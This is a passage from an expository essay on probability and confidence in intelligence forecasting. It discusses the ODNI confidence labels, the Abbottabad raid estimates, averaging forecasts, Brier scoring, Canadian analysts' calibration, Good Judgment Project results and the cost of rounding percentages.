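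ODNI's directive does not define the three confidence levels, and it allows analysts to base them on their own understanding of the topic as well as their sources. The National Intelligence University found that most agencies agreed on the three labels but not on the criteria. All of them gave the most weight to source quality. Some also considered how many assumptions the analysts had made, how hard the question was and whether somebody might be deceiving them.

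The Iran estimate did not follow its own definitions. Its key judgements used "confidence" 19 times to express probability, and never gave both a likelihood and a confidence level for the same judgement. One judgement, made "with moderate confidence", was that Iran had not restarted its weapons programme by mid-2007. Friedman and Zeckhauser point out that a reader could not tell whether this left a 20 per cent chance that Iran was working on a bomb or a 60 per cent chance. They also noticed that the estimate tended to use words of likelihood for the future and words of confidence for things that had already happened. But an analyst can be just as unsure about the past, and a reader needs the odds there too.

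The confusion between likelihood and confidence is old. In a 1976 experiment, the Defense Intelligence Agency kept them separate by giving each judgement a percentage for its likelihood and a letter for the analyst's confidence in the sources, but it then abandoned the experiment. In 1984, according to the National Intelligence University, a committee on Soviet weapons drew up a "Confidence Level Table" that matched phrases of likelihood to ranges of probability.

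In January 2025, the CIA announced that it judged with low confidence that a research-related origin of the COVID-19 pandemic was more likely than a natural one. "More likely" expresses a probability above 50 per cent if those are the only two explanations, though it could be 51 or 80. "Low confidence" describes the basis for the judgement. A reader who confuses the two may conclude that the CIA thought a laboratory origin improbable, while one who overlooks "low confidence" may take the judgement for a finding. ODNI tells analysts to avoid combining a confidence level and a comparison of likelihoods in one sentence in their products. The announcement would have been much harder to misread if it had given a percentage in one sentence and described the evidence in the next.

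### The three parts of analytic confidence

Even when analysts use the labels correctly, each one covers several different things. Friedman and Zeckhauser, in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making*, divide analytic confidence into three parts:

- Reliability of available evidence is how far the judgement rests on facts about the case, as opposed to what the analyst assumed beforehand.
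- Range of reasonable opinion is how widely sensible people could differ about the likelihood.
- Responsiveness to new information is how much the estimate might move if analysts kept investigating with the time and money they have. The less it would move, the more confident they should be.

Two American decisions show how the parts can diverge. In 2007 the CIA's director, Michael Hayden, briefed President Bush on a nuclear reactor that Syria was building at al-Kibar. In spring 2011 President Obama had to decide whether to raid a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, where Osama bin Laden might be living.

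| | Al-Kibar, 2007 | Abbottabad, 2011 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Likelihood | Virtually certain that the site was military | Estimates from 30 or 40 to 95% |
| Evidence | No sign of the rest of a weapons programme | Circumstantial |
| Disagreement | Little | A lot |
| Chance of learning more | Good, and the reactor was years from producing weapons-grade material | Poor, because the CIA had used up its feasible methods |
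| Decision | No American strike | Raid |

Hayden told Bush that the reactor was of course part of a weapons programme. But he could find no plant for reprocessing the fuel and no work on a weapon, so he gave the judgement with low confidence. Bush replied that his policy required an imminent threat, and declined to strike. Israel destroyed the reactor later that year. An analyst could fairly have reported low confidence to both Bush and Obama, even though only Bush could safely wait.

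Hayden's briefing also counts against the National Intelligence University's view that near-certainty with low confidence is nonsensical. He was nearly certain because of what he already believed about Syria, but his confidence was low because he had so little direct evidence. In the terms of the troop example, his likelihood came almost entirely from the base rate. Friedman and Zeckhauser give the more ordinary example of a doctor who has not examined a patient but tells her, probably correctly, that she almost certainly does not have a particular disease, simply because it is rare.

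The two researchers tested whether officials use these distinctions in an experiment with 223 national security professionals at the National War College, where officers and civil servants study in mid-career. Each participant read about a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a plan to restrict air travel after a reported terrorist plot. In the hostage story, the researchers randomly varied four details: whether analysts put the chance that the hostages were in a certain compound at 60 or 75 per cent, whether they had little or a lot of reliable evidence, whether they disagreed significantly or minimally, and whether they expected their assessment to change with more work. The officials rated on seven-point scales whether to act, whether to gather more information, whether acting was ethically problematic and whether it would be hard to defend in public.

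Likelihood and each part of confidence affected at least two of the four ratings. The effect of evidence reliability on the rating of whether to act narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06), but the effects of the other three factors passed it. As the researchers had predicted, responsiveness affected the wish to gather more information at least twice as much as any other rating. Officials were therefore using information that a single label would have hidden. However, the stories described each part in a short, clear phrase, which real estimates rarely do.

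In a second experiment, the researchers asked 1,000 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks, to forecast political events and rate their forecasts on each of the three parts of confidence. Respondents gave all three parts the same rating only 17 per cent of the time, and their ratings varied consistently from question to question. On whether Hillary Clinton would win the 2016 election, for instance, they thought that they had unusually reliable evidence and were unlikely to change their minds, but that reasonable people could easily disagree. Untrained people can therefore tell the parts apart, but the researchers did not check whether forecasts rated as well founded were more likely to be right.

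### Was bin Laden in Abbottabad?

The debate over whether bin Laden was living in the Abbottabad compound continued through about 40 intelligence reviews. The CIA had followed a man it suspected of being his former courier there, but the owner could also have been another terrorist, a drug dealer or a rich recluse. The leader of the CIA's bin Laden team put the likelihood that it was bin Laden at 95 per cent, and Michael Morell, a senior CIA official, put it at 60. Most people put it at about 80. A "Red Team" told to argue against the evidence put it at 30 or 40, depending on the account. Obama complained that the discussion offered "not more certainty but more confusion", and decided that the odds were about 50/50.

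Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, argue that a range of estimates can be condensed into one figure. They ask the reader to imagine two urns of marbles, one with 40 per cent red marbles and the other with 80 per cent. Someone who wins a prize for drawing red, but can't tell the urns apart, is equally likely to draw from either and so has a 60 per cent chance of winning. She should bet as she would on a single urn with 60 per cent red. If she thinks she is twice as likely to have the 80 per cent urn, her chance is 67 per cent. By the same logic, four equally credible estimates of 40, 60, 80 and 95 per cent can be replaced by their average, 69 per cent.

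The spread drops out because of how likelihood enters a decision. If a raid gains G when bin Laden is there and loses L when he is not, its expected value is

pG − (1 − p)L

where p is the likelihood. This is a straight line in p, so averaging the results at 40 and 80 per cent gives the same value as using 60 per cent once.

Many people nevertheless prefer known odds to unknown ones. The economist Daniel Ellsberg pointed out that they will pay extra to draw from an urn with 50 red and 50 black marbles instead of one with an unknown mix, whichever colour wins. If this preference reflected their beliefs, they would have to think red and black were each less than 50 per cent likely in the unknown urn, which is impossible. Friedman and Zeckhauser allow decision makers to be cautious, but want them to apply that caution when they value success and failure. An analyst who adjusts the likelihood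 instead will understate the chance of finding bin Laden and overstate the chance of a terrorist attack, and the reader won't know by how much.

The 69 per cent is less secure than this reasoning, because it depends on the weights. "Most people" were at about 80, so weighting everyone equally would give more than 69. Leaving out the Red Team, which was deliberately biased, gives 78. The team leader may have been too attached to his own evidence, and leaving him out as well brings the figure back to 70. Friedman and Zeckhauser accept that the weights are subjective, but want analysts to settle them before the meeting, because a president knows less about the evidence and often hardly knows his advisers. Their argument proves that a range with weights implies a single figure, but a range without weights implies one only if the reader takes the omission to mean that the weights are equal.

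The rule also applies only to a range of likelihoods for one event. If estimates of another country's arsenal run from 10 to 50 warheads, Friedman and Zeckhauser would keep the whole range, since preparing for 30 could be disastrous if there are 50.

Bin Laden was in the compound, so the penalties under the Brier score were 0.36 for the estimate of 40 per cent, 0.16 for 60, 0.04 for 80 and almost nothing for 95, an average of 0.14. The penalty was 0.10 for the combined estimate of 69 per cent and 0.25 for Obama's 50/50. One outcome proves little, but if the compound had been empty, the combined estimate would still have had a lower penalty than the average of the four, 0.47 compared with 0.52. Because a squared penalty grows faster than the error, the average of several forecasts can never score worse than those forecasts do on average.

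### Shared and separate evidence

Averaging makes sense when everyone has seen the same evidence. Morell thought this was true of the Abbottabad debate, and attributed the differences in people's estimates to their past experience. Officials who had recently succeeded in hunting terrorists trusted the evidence. Morell was wary because he had worked on the mistaken assessments of Iraq's weapons. Averaging lets some of these leanings cancel out.

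When analysts hold different evidence, averaging their estimates can be badly misleading. Friedman and Zeckhauser imagine two analysts who both initially give a country a 5 per cent chance of attacking its neighbour this year. One learns that the country is secretly importing huge quantities of arms and raises the estimate to 30 per cent. The other learns of large unannounced air force exercises and raises it to 40 per cent. The average is 35 per cent, but each analyst would have gone higher after seeing the other's evidence.

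The odds formula shows how much higher the combined probability should be. Going from 5 to 30 per cent takes a likelihood ratio of about 8.1, and going from 5 to 40 takes about 12.7. Multiplying the starting odds of 1 to 19 by both ratios gives odds of about 5.4 to 1, or 84 per cent, which is more than twice the average of the two estimates. This assumes that the two pieces of evidence are independent apart from their connection to an attack. If the country is importing arms and training pilots because it fears being attacked itself, each piece partly repeats the other and the right answer is lower. The simplest solution is to show everyone all the evidence before asking for numbers.

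Thousands of volunteers on the internet can't do that, and nobody knows exactly how much of their evidence overlaps. The Good Judgment Project solved the problem by trial and error, averaging the forecasters' odds and raising the result to a power estimated from the data. A power above one moves the combined forecast towards 0 or 100 per cent, whichever is nearer. With a power of two, for example, 70 per cent (odds of 7 to 3) becomes odds of 49 to 9, or 84 per cent. Mellers and colleagues report that this method beat the simple average of a control group by as much as 60 per cent. The method also gave less weight to old forecasts and more to forecasters who had good records or put in more effort, so raising the odds to a power explains only part of the gain.

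Such a push was not justified for the Abbottabad estimates, because several officials who each reach 70 per cent from the same file provide no more evidence than the file contains.

### When to wait

A single likelihood is no longer enough once a decision maker can postpone the decision. Friedman and Zeckhauser describe three situations that Obama might have faced in April 2011, each with a likelihood of 70 per cent.

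| Situation | Possible estimates a month later |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing more to collect | 60%, 70% or 80%, equally likely |
| Some new information | 80% (chance 75%), 50% (chance 20%) or 0% (chance 5%) |
| A possible answer | 100% (chance 35%), 70% (chance 50%) or 0% (chance 15%) |

In each row, the later estimates, weighted by their probabilities, average 70 per cent. This average must equal the current estimate, because an analyst who expects her estimate to rise should raise it now. Readers can also use this to check her estimates. If she says 70 per cent and adds that next month's reports will probably raise the figure and can't lower it, her 70 is too low.

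Suppose the president would order the raid at any likelihood above 40 per cent. If there is nothing more to collect, waiting can't change his decision. In the second situation, waiting gives him a 5 per cent chance of avoiding a raid on the wrong house, and in the third a 15 per cent chance. He has to weigh that against the risk that the people in the compound notice the surveillance and leave. If his threshold were 65 per cent instead, even the first situation would give him a one-in-three chance of changing his mind.

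Disagreement among analysts is not in itself a reason to wait, because it may continue however long they study the file. Yet when the officials at the National War College read that further work was unlikely to change the assessment, their average support for gathering more information was 5.0 out of 7 if the analysts disagreed and 4.3 if they agreed. Friedman and Zeckhauser call this a sensible way to handle uncertainty. That judgement fits poorly with their earlier argument that delay is worthwhile only if the estimate might change, although an official might reasonably want time to find out why colleagues disagree.

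### Can a unique event have a probability?

Bin Laden was either in the Abbottabad compound or not, and the situation could not be repeated to count how often he was there. Mellers and colleagues name John Stuart Mill and John Maynard Keynes among those who doubted that such events have probabilities. Keynes's examples in 1937 included the prospect of a European war. The economist Frank Knight had made a related distinction in 1921 between risk, where the odds can be measured, and uncertainty, where they can't. If these writers are right, "70 per cent" is the wrong kind of answer to most questions in intelligence, and Kent was wrong to confine his unmodified "possible" to a few of them.

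One reply is that every event is unique in some respect. Even coin tosses differ from one another, and we group them because we think the differences don't matter. This makes the distinction between coin tosses and wars less sharp, but wars are still harder to group because people disagree more about which ones belong together.

Decision theorists reply that a probability can measure belief. Friedman and Zeckhauser describe a way to find it. Someone chooses between two bets for the same prize. She wins the first if a certain foreign leader falls by the end of the year, and the second if she draws a red marble from an urn in which 30 of the 100 marbles are red. If she prefers the second, she thinks the leader's fall is at most 30 per cent likely. The experimenter changes the number of red marbles until she no longer cares which bet she gets, and that number is her probability. The method works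 for an event that can happen only once, but it establishes only what she believes, which is not enough for a general who has to act on the number. The statistician Frank Lad, whom they quote, accepts that on this view an answer can be wrong only if it is dishonest.

A stated percentage can also rest on the analyst's record. Her judgements form a class even if each event is unique, so anyone with that record can use the scoring methods of Brier and his successors to test whether they are calibrated. The Good Judgment Project collected over a million forecasts on more than 500 questions, such as who would be inaugurated as president of Russia in 2012. According to Mellers and colleagues, 86 per cent of its combined forecasts were on the right side of 50 per cent. That figure alone measures neither calibration nor skill, because someone who always bets on the status quo will often be on the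 right side too. The top 2 per cent of forecasters in each year provide better evidence, because they stayed accurate on new questions year after year. If their numbers had been arbitrary, their accuracy should have fallen.

A forecaster's good record supports their next percentage only if the next question resembles the ones already scored. The tournament questions had clear answers, and the organisers could score them within the project's four years. Keynes was also thinking of questions such as the price of copper twenty years ahead, and doing well on this year's elections shows very little about a forecaster's ability to answer those.

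## Have intelligence forecasts turned out to be calibrated?

Scoring an agency's forecasts requires knowing the likelihood stated in each one and what actually happened. The Middle East and Africa Division of Canada's Intelligence Assessment Secretariat, which writes assessments for the Privy Council Office and other senior officials, made this possible by assigning numerical probabilities to most of its forecasts from March 2005 to December 2011. In one forecast, it gave a one-in-ten chance that either of two countries would decide on an offensive war within six months. Mandel and Barnes compared 1,514 of these numerical forecasts with what happened.

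The division's 15 analysts could choose from nine values: 0, 10, 25, 40, 50, 60, 75, 90 and 100 per cent. One analyst usually drafted a forecast, other experts commented on it and a manager reviewed it, so each forecast was the division's work more than any one person's. The numbers appeared only in the internal versions of reports. Mandel recalls in Policy Options that they served as a reminder to analysts of what their words were supposed to mean, and that Barnes was already tracking outcomes when the two men met.

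The division made 2,315 unconditional forecasts. Of these, 1,943 had a numerical probability, and 1,562 of those had a clear outcome. The researchers dropped another 48 because a team had written them or some data were missing, which left 1,514, just under two thirds of the total. Two experts from outside the division each judged the outcomes of a separate set of forecasts. As a check, both also judged the same 50 forecasts, and they agreed on 90 per cent.

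The analysts' forecasts had a Brier score of 0.074, which is the outcome variance (0.240) minus discrimination (0.182) plus calibration error (0.016). Giving the overall base rate every time would have scored 0.240, and the analysts removed about three quarters of that by separating events that happened from events that did not. They were on the right side of even odds 94 per cent of the time and seldom gave probabilities between 40 and 60 per cent. Experience helped a little, since in pairs of one event that happened and one that did not, senior analysts had given the higher probability to the one that happened about 95 per cent of the time, compared with about 91 per cent for junior analysts.

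Most of the calibration error came from underconfidence, meaning that the numbers were too close to 50 per cent. Events rated at 75 per cent happened more often than that, and events rated at 25 per cent less often. The average gap was 7.6 points. It was wider on questions the coders classed as harder (a median of 10.6 points, against 4.4 for easier ones) and on those that mattered more to policy makers (7.1 against 4.4).

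This is the reverse of the usual pattern, in which people are most overconfident on hard questions. Mandel and Barnes suspect a professional habit of caution. Analysts have to defend their forecasts to managers and sceptical readers, and they probably hedge most when a question is difficult and a mistake would have serious consequences. This explanation fits the figures, but nobody tested it by varying the pressure on the analysts. Such caution can also mislead officials. An official who will act only at 80 per cent does nothing when the analyst says 75, even if such events happen nine times in ten.

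### Correcting the numbers afterwards

An agency that knows its analysts are too cautious can push their numbers outwards before anyone uses them. Mandel and Barnes used the formula

t = fᵃ / (fᵃ + (1 − f)ᵃ)

where f is the stated probability, t is the corrected one and a sets the strength of the push. This amounts to raising the odds to the power a, as the Good Judgment Project did when it combined its volunteers' forecasts. Mandel and Barnes tried powers from 1, which changes nothing, to 3, and 2.2 gave the lowest calibration error. A forecast of 75 per cent has odds of 3 to 1. Three to the power 2.2 is about 11.2, and odds of 11.2 to 1 are a probability of about 92 per cent.

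| Stated | After the formula | Nearest value on the division's scale |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 71% | 75% |
| 75% | 92% | 90% |
| 90% | 99% | 100% |

Numbers below 50 per cent move towards zero by the same amounts. The typical gap between stated probability and observed frequency (the square root of the calibration error) fell from 12.7 points to 4.2, or to 4.6 when the researchers used only values on the division's scale. The Brier score improved much less, from 0.074 to about 0.060, because the formula does not change how the forecasts sort the cases.

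Mandel and Barnes chose the power of 2.2 to fit the same 1,514 forecasts on which they measured the improvement, without testing it on new ones, and they warn against reading too much into the result. The fit is probably close, because they adjusted only one number and had so many forecasts. A change in behaviour is a bigger worry. If analysts learned that they had been too timid and became bolder, the formula would push their new numbers too far. Officials who had already learned to read the division's "75" as "90" would adjust the corrected numbers again. An agency with overconfident analysts would make its forecasts worse by copying the formula, because it makes forecasts more extreme. The data are public, so anyone can fit the power on half of the forecasts and test it on the other half. Fitting it on the early years and testing it on the later ones would be more informative.

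The version restricted to the division's scale also turns 90 per cent into 100 and 10 per cent into zero. An analyst's warning of a one-in-ten chance of a coup would reach the reader as a statement that there will be no coup, and an average hides this drawback.

### Were the forecasts too easy?

The score of 0.074 excludes the numbered forecasts with ambiguous outcomes, about 20 per cent of them. It also excludes the 16 per cent of unconditional forecasts that had no number because the analysts had written "could" or "might". When Mandel and Barnes counted the ambiguous outcomes as 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, depending on which way the evidence leaned, the score rose to 0.090. When they instead treated every "could" and "might" as 50 per cent, it rose to 0.097.

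Both figures are still good, but the check on ambiguous outcomes is lenient. A forecast of 90 per cent gets a penalty of only 0.16 if the outcome counts as 0.5, whereas the penalty would have been 0.81 if clearer wording had shown the forecast to be wrong. If the analysts had given 90 per cent to all of the roughly 380 ambiguous forecasts, and half had proved false under a clear definition, the overall score would be about 0.14. Those assumptions are pessimistic, and 0.14 is still much better than the 0.25 that someone would get by always saying 50 per cent, but it is nearly double the published figure.

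Tetlock and Mellers (2014), who belonged to the Good Judgment Project, raised a different objection in *Judging political judgment*. They suspected that the Canadian analysts had faced easy questions. More than half of the forecasts had a penalty of 0 or 0.01, which an analyst can get only by being nearly certain and right. (The rest must have averaged about 0.14 or more.) About 59 per cent looked less than six months ahead, and 96 per cent less than a year. The coders had classed 55 per cent of the forecasts as "harder", but only after the events, when outcomes tend to look more predictable than they were. Tetlock and Mellers also asked what the "harder" forecasts were being compared with.

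The outcome variance of 0.240 means that the events occurred about 40 or 60 per cent of the time. Easy questions can produce the same figure, so it does not show that the forecasts were difficult. For example, a set might contain 50 forecasts about whether an entrenched ruler will still be in power in six months and 50 about whether a peaceful country will invade its neighbour. About half of these events would occur, and it would be easy to predict which ones.

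Mandel and Barnes (2017) tested the objection that easy questions were producing the good results in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, a follow-up with 3,622 forecasts. They could translate the wording of 2,013 of these into probabilities, and again found very good calibration and discrimination, along with underconfidence. The key judgements, which carry the most authority in a report, did as well as the rest. They also looked at forecasts of 5 per cent or less and 95 per cent or more, reasoning that analysts are most certain when a question is easy. These forecasts discriminated less well than the more hesitant ones, which is hard to explain if the objection is right. This evidence is not conclusive, because analysts can also be very sure about hard questions.

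The other 1,609 forecasts, 44 per cent of the total, were too vague to code. When Mandel and Barnes treated each of these as a 50 per cent probability, the full set still did much better than various kinds of guesswork. But a reader would have learned little from the vague forecasts about how likely something was.

Readers may also have lost some of the accuracy of the coded forecasts. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, reviewed about ten years of this Canadian research and reanalysed the data. The forecasts were accurate and underconfident whether or not the analysts had assigned numbers themselves. But accuracy dropped substantially when the researchers scored the words as readers would interpret them without the numbers. The calibrated forecasts were therefore in the internal versions, where "very unlikely" had "1/10" next to it, while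 the division's customers received only the words. Mandel and Irwin recommend giving the customers the numbers.

### Less flattering records

Studies of American intelligence have found more overconfidence. Lehner and colleagues had reviewers infer probabilities from the wording of published forecasts, then compared them with the outcomes of 144 events from ten documents. Two of the documents were National Intelligence Estimates, and the others came from the private firms Jane's and Stratfor. At six of the seven levels of certainty with enough cases to assess, events happened less often than the wording implied. The typical gap was about 10 percentage points, though some levels were well calibrated. Of the 34 events rated at 80 per cent, 28 occurred.

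*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) summarises two other American studies. Nicholas Miller examined 199 judgements about nuclear proliferation in National Intelligence Estimates and found that they were quite overconfident at first but improved over time. Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner found that 99 forecasts on a range of subjects were overconfident in some areas, underconfident in others and poorly calibrated overall. These samples are small, but the American results are enough reason not to assume that other agencies resemble the Canadian division.

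Philip Tetlock's long study of political experts, published as a book in 2005, is the best-known evidence against expert forecasting. His experts were on average 12 points more confident than they were accurate. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) reports that the gap exceeded 20 points when experts made long-term forecasts in their own fields, and was only about 3 points when people made short-term forecasts outside their fields. People forecasting outside their fields were no less accurate than the specialists. Even the forecasts of Tetlock's best forecasters explained only about 20 per cent of the variance in outcomes, compared with 76 per cent for those of the Canadian analysts.

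Tetlock's experts answered anonymously and often had to look five years ahead or more, whereas the Canadian analysts mostly looked less than a year ahead and their managers knew who had written each forecast. Tetlock and Mellers accept that the earlier study did not prove that analysts cannot improve, but add that the newer studies have not shown that analysts are typically well calibrated.

The largest collection of judgements by national security officials comes from surveys at four military colleges. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) covers 1,894 officers and civilians from more than 40 NATO allies and partners, who estimated the chances that 30 to 40 statements were true, such as that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Statements they gave a 90 per cent chance were true only 57 per cent of the time, and those they gave a 10 per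 cent chance were true 32 per cent of the time. All 19 groups were overconfident, and 96 per cent of the participants would have scored better if they had been less certain in every judgement. They did about as badly as 775 people who took one of the surveys online.

These officials were giving quick answers to a questionnaire, mostly about present facts, while the Canadian analysts were writing reports on regions they had studied for years. The survey therefore measures intuition. It is still useful because the officials came from the same kind of profession as the Canadian analysts and were badly overconfident, so profession alone can't explain the Canadian results. The drafting and review of forecasts may matter a good deal, and so may the choice of questions, since almost anyone will look overconfident on a survey with many surprising facts.

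### Training, teams and feedback

The Good Judgment Project provides better evidence about causes, because its researchers assigned people to different conditions at random. The project took part in a tournament run by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for US intelligence agencies. Moore and colleagues analysed 494,552 forecasts that 2,860 volunteers made on 344 questions over three years. They took the outcome that the volunteer thought most likely in each forecast, and compared the probabilities volunteers gave these outcomes with how often the outcomes occurred.

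Some of the volunteers worked alone and others in online teams of about 15, and half of each group first took an hour of training. On average, the volunteers were 65.4 per cent confident and were right 63.3 per cent of the time, a gap of 2.1 points, although the paper's summary gives it as 3.

| Condition | Average confidence | Correct | Overconfidence, in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alone, no training | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 |
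| Alone, trained | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 |
| Team, no training | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 |
| Team, trained | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 |

Besides the advice on reference classes and averaging, the training encouraged people to use statistical models where they could, warned them about overconfidence, and gave them a short test in which they had to say how sure they were of each answer. The training mainly made people less confident, and this lasted through the forecasting year. Working in teams mainly made people more accurate. Members could share news, explain their forecasts and criticise each other's. They never met, and had no reason to get along except to forecast well, so a committee of colleagues might not benefit as much.

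*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports that training forecasters and putting them in teams also improved overall accuracy in the first two years. The results held under the Brier score, the logarithmic score and a third proper scoring rule, so they did not depend on how heavily the rule penalised confident mistakes.

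Even in this tournament, people who claimed certainty were often wrong. Forecasts at 100 per cent made up 7.8 per cent of the total and came true only 84 per cent of the time. Those at 95 per cent came true 90 per cent of the time. The worst of the extreme forecasts were made early in a question's life, when events had the most time to go another way. An agency that wanted one simple rule could reasonably ask for a written justification of every forecast at 100 per cent.

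The tournament's clear-cut questions usually closed within a year. The organisers tried to leave out events with a probability below 10 or above 90 per cent so that volunteers could not earn a good record from obvious cases. But short horizons helped. Mellers and colleagues report that in the second year, the average penalty for untrained people working alone fell from 0.46 in a question's first week to 0.26 in its last, on Brier's original scale from 0 to 2. For trained teams, it fell from 0.40 to 0.16.

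Every volunteer also received regular Brier scores and saw a leader board. Moore and colleagues think this feedback was probably important. Weather forecasters, who are famously well calibrated, get feedback every day. Tetlock's experts had no prompt feedback, no training and no rewards for accuracy. But the tournament could not measure the effect of feedback, because everyone received it. Volunteers with three years of practice were no better calibrated than those with one, which is some evidence against the idea that people learn calibration gradually from their scores. Knowing that their forecasts will be checked may be enough to make people careful from the start. A short warning can also help, at least for a while. In the survey of NATO officials, two minutes of training significantly reduced overconfidence.

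### Do confidence ratings predict accuracy?

All these studies score likelihoods. They do not test whether judgements that agencies publish with "high confidence" prove right more often than those with "low confidence", as readers probably assume they do. The closest evidence comes from the tournament, where volunteers gave a rating from 1 to 5 with each probability forecast. In the first two years they rated their expertise on the question, and in the third their confidence in the forecast, from "not at all" to "extremely". Moore and colleagues found no strong relation between these ratings and accuracy or calibration in any year.

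A volunteer's self-assessment is a weaker basis for a confidence rating than an agency's review of its sources, so official confidence labels might do better. To find out, an agency would have to compare forecasts with the same likelihood but different labels. If confidence means what ODNI intends and analysts are calibrated, "70 per cent, high confidence" and "70 per cent, low confidence" should both come true about 70 per cent of the time. The low-confidence estimates should change more as new reports arrive, so the agency would need to keep every revision as well as the outcomes.

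### Why few agencies keep score

Most intelligence agencies do not keep the records they would need to know how accurate their forecasts are or in which direction their analysts tend to err. The reasons are partly practical, since analysts seldom use numbers and tracking hundreds of outcomes takes a lot of time. But Lehner and colleagues also met objections in principle when they raised the subject of keeping such records with American analysts.

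Some analysts told Lehner and colleagues that forecasts could not be scored, because a forecast can change what it predicts. If a government reads that an attack is likely and prevents it, the forecast will look wrong. Lehner and colleagues reply that a scorer can measure this effect by comparing the accuracy of forecasts that might have influenced events with that of forecasts that could not. They saw no sign of the effect in their own small collection of forecasts, but most of those came from private firms and probably had little influence on governments.

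Others said that scoring would discourage early warnings, which must come before an attack is probable if there is to be time to prepare. Giving each warning a probability removes this objection. An analyst who warns of ten dangers, each with a 10 per cent probability, is calibrated if nine of them never materialise, even though those nine warnings would look like false alarms without the numbers.

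Analysts also have personal reasons to avoid a record of their accuracy. The Brier score penalises a missed war and a false alarm equally, but politicians do not. Tetlock and Mellers note that an analyst whose only mistake was about World War III should not expect public praise. They describe agencies that alternate between the two kinds of error, with analysts warning more readily after a missed attack and less readily after a false alarm. This changes how often analysts raise the alarm but does not make them better at telling real threats from imaginary ones.

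Many analysts would rather review the reasoning behind individual forecasts and draw lessons from it. Such reviews are useful, but they rely on memories, which are distorted by knowing the outcome. Tetlock's experts remembered their probabilities as 10 to 15 percentage points closer to the outcome than they were. Someone who had said 60 per cent would recall saying 70 or more if the event occurred, and about 50 if it did not. Vague wording makes such errors easier, because "may occur" can seem in hindsight to have meant that the event was likely or that it was unlikely.

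An agency that doesn't score its forecasts can't tell whether its training works. Mandel and Tetlock (2018) argue in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* that the accepted methods of analysis came from respected insiders whose ideas nobody tested systematically, and that some of these methods may make forecasts worse. Lehner and colleagues also began with an untested belief. They expected analysts to be far less accurate than the analysts themselves thought, but when they counted the 144 outcomes, they found only slight overconfidence.

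## Do precise percentages tell a reader more than a few fixed phrases?

Agencies could score forecasts far more easily if analysts wrote percentages, but many people in intelligence think percentages would do more harm than good. Mark Lowenthal warns in a leading textbook that numbers can convey "a degree of precision that does not exist", and asks what separates a seven-in-ten chance from a six-in-ten chance besides greater conviction. In 2007 the US National Intelligence Council defended its use of words by saying that precise ratings "would imply more rigor than we intend". The Defense Intelligence Agency told its analysts in January 2015 that it did not condone using percentages to express likelihood.

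Critics who object to false precision argue that world politics is too complex for anyone to tell 60 per cent from 70, so the digits are arbitrary. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, describe two further worries, about how people handle numbers. Officials may mistake a number for a scientific result and act on it too readily. Analysts may naturally think about uncertainty in words, so that writing numbers is like writing in a second language and leads to avoidable mistakes.

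Vague wording has drawbacks too. When General Stanley McChrystal recommended sending 40,000 more soldiers to Afghanistan in 2009, he told President Obama that this offered "the best prospect for success". The best available prospect can still be poor, and McChrystal did not explicitly address whether the extra soldiers would improve the chance of success enough to justify sending them.

### Rounding 888,328 forecasts

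Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, tested whether fine distinctions between percentages are arbitrary. They used 888,328 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project's tournament, made by 1,832 volunteers on 380 yes-or-no questions between 2011 and 2015. They made the percentages coarser and scored the forecasts again. If the finer distinctions were arbitrary, removing them should not have made the forecasts less accurate.

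The researchers divided the scale from 0 to 100 per cent into bands and replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its band. With three equal bands, for example, everything from 67 to 100 per cent became 83.3. They assigned forecasts on a boundary to the higher or lower band at random. They then compared a group's average Brier score on each question before and after rounding, so a rise from 0.160 to 0.200 counted as a 25 per cent loss of accuracy. They treated each question as one observation because all the forecasts on a question depend on the same result.

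The bands imitated four ways in which US agencies express uncertainty. Phrases such as "we assess" and "we judge" suggest only that a statement is probably true, which divides the probability scale in two. Low, moderate and high confidence divide it in three when analysts use them in place of a likelihood, as they did in a 2017 assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 US election. The CIA and the FBI had "high confidence" that Vladimir Putin had tried to help Donald Trump win, while the National Security Agency had "moderate confidence", and none of the key judgements used the likelihood scale printed in the same report. The other two schemes were the National Intelligence Council's seven equal bands and ODNI's seven unequal ones, which are narrow at the ends.

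Suppose a forecaster gives 97 per cent to each of 100 events, and 97 of them happen. Her squared error is (0.97 − 1)² = 0.0009 for each event that happens and 0.97² = 0.9409 for each of the other three, an average of 0.029. If she gives each event 83.3 per cent instead, the error on each of the three misses falls to 0.694. But the error on each of the 97 hits rises to 0.028, about 31 times what it was, and the average rises to 0.048.

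| Scheme | 97% becomes | Average penalty | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ODNI's bands | 97% | 0.029 | None |
| Seven equal bands | 93% | 0.031 | 6% |
| Three bands | 83% | 0.048 | 64% |
| Two bands | 75% | 0.078 | 166% |

The average loss across the real forecasts depended heavily on the forecasters' skill. The last row of the next table covers the "superforecasters", the project's name for the top 2 per cent of forecasters each year.

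| Forecasters | Brier score before rounding | ODNI's bands | Seven equal bands | Three bands | Two bands |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 0.153 | 0.7% | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Alone, untrained | 0.189 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Team, trained | 0.136 | 0.8% | 3.3% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters | 0.093 | 6.1% | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

The superforecasters' percentage losses look very large partly because their penalties were so small to begin with. Their median loss was 142 per cent with two bands and 1.7 per cent with ODNI's bands.

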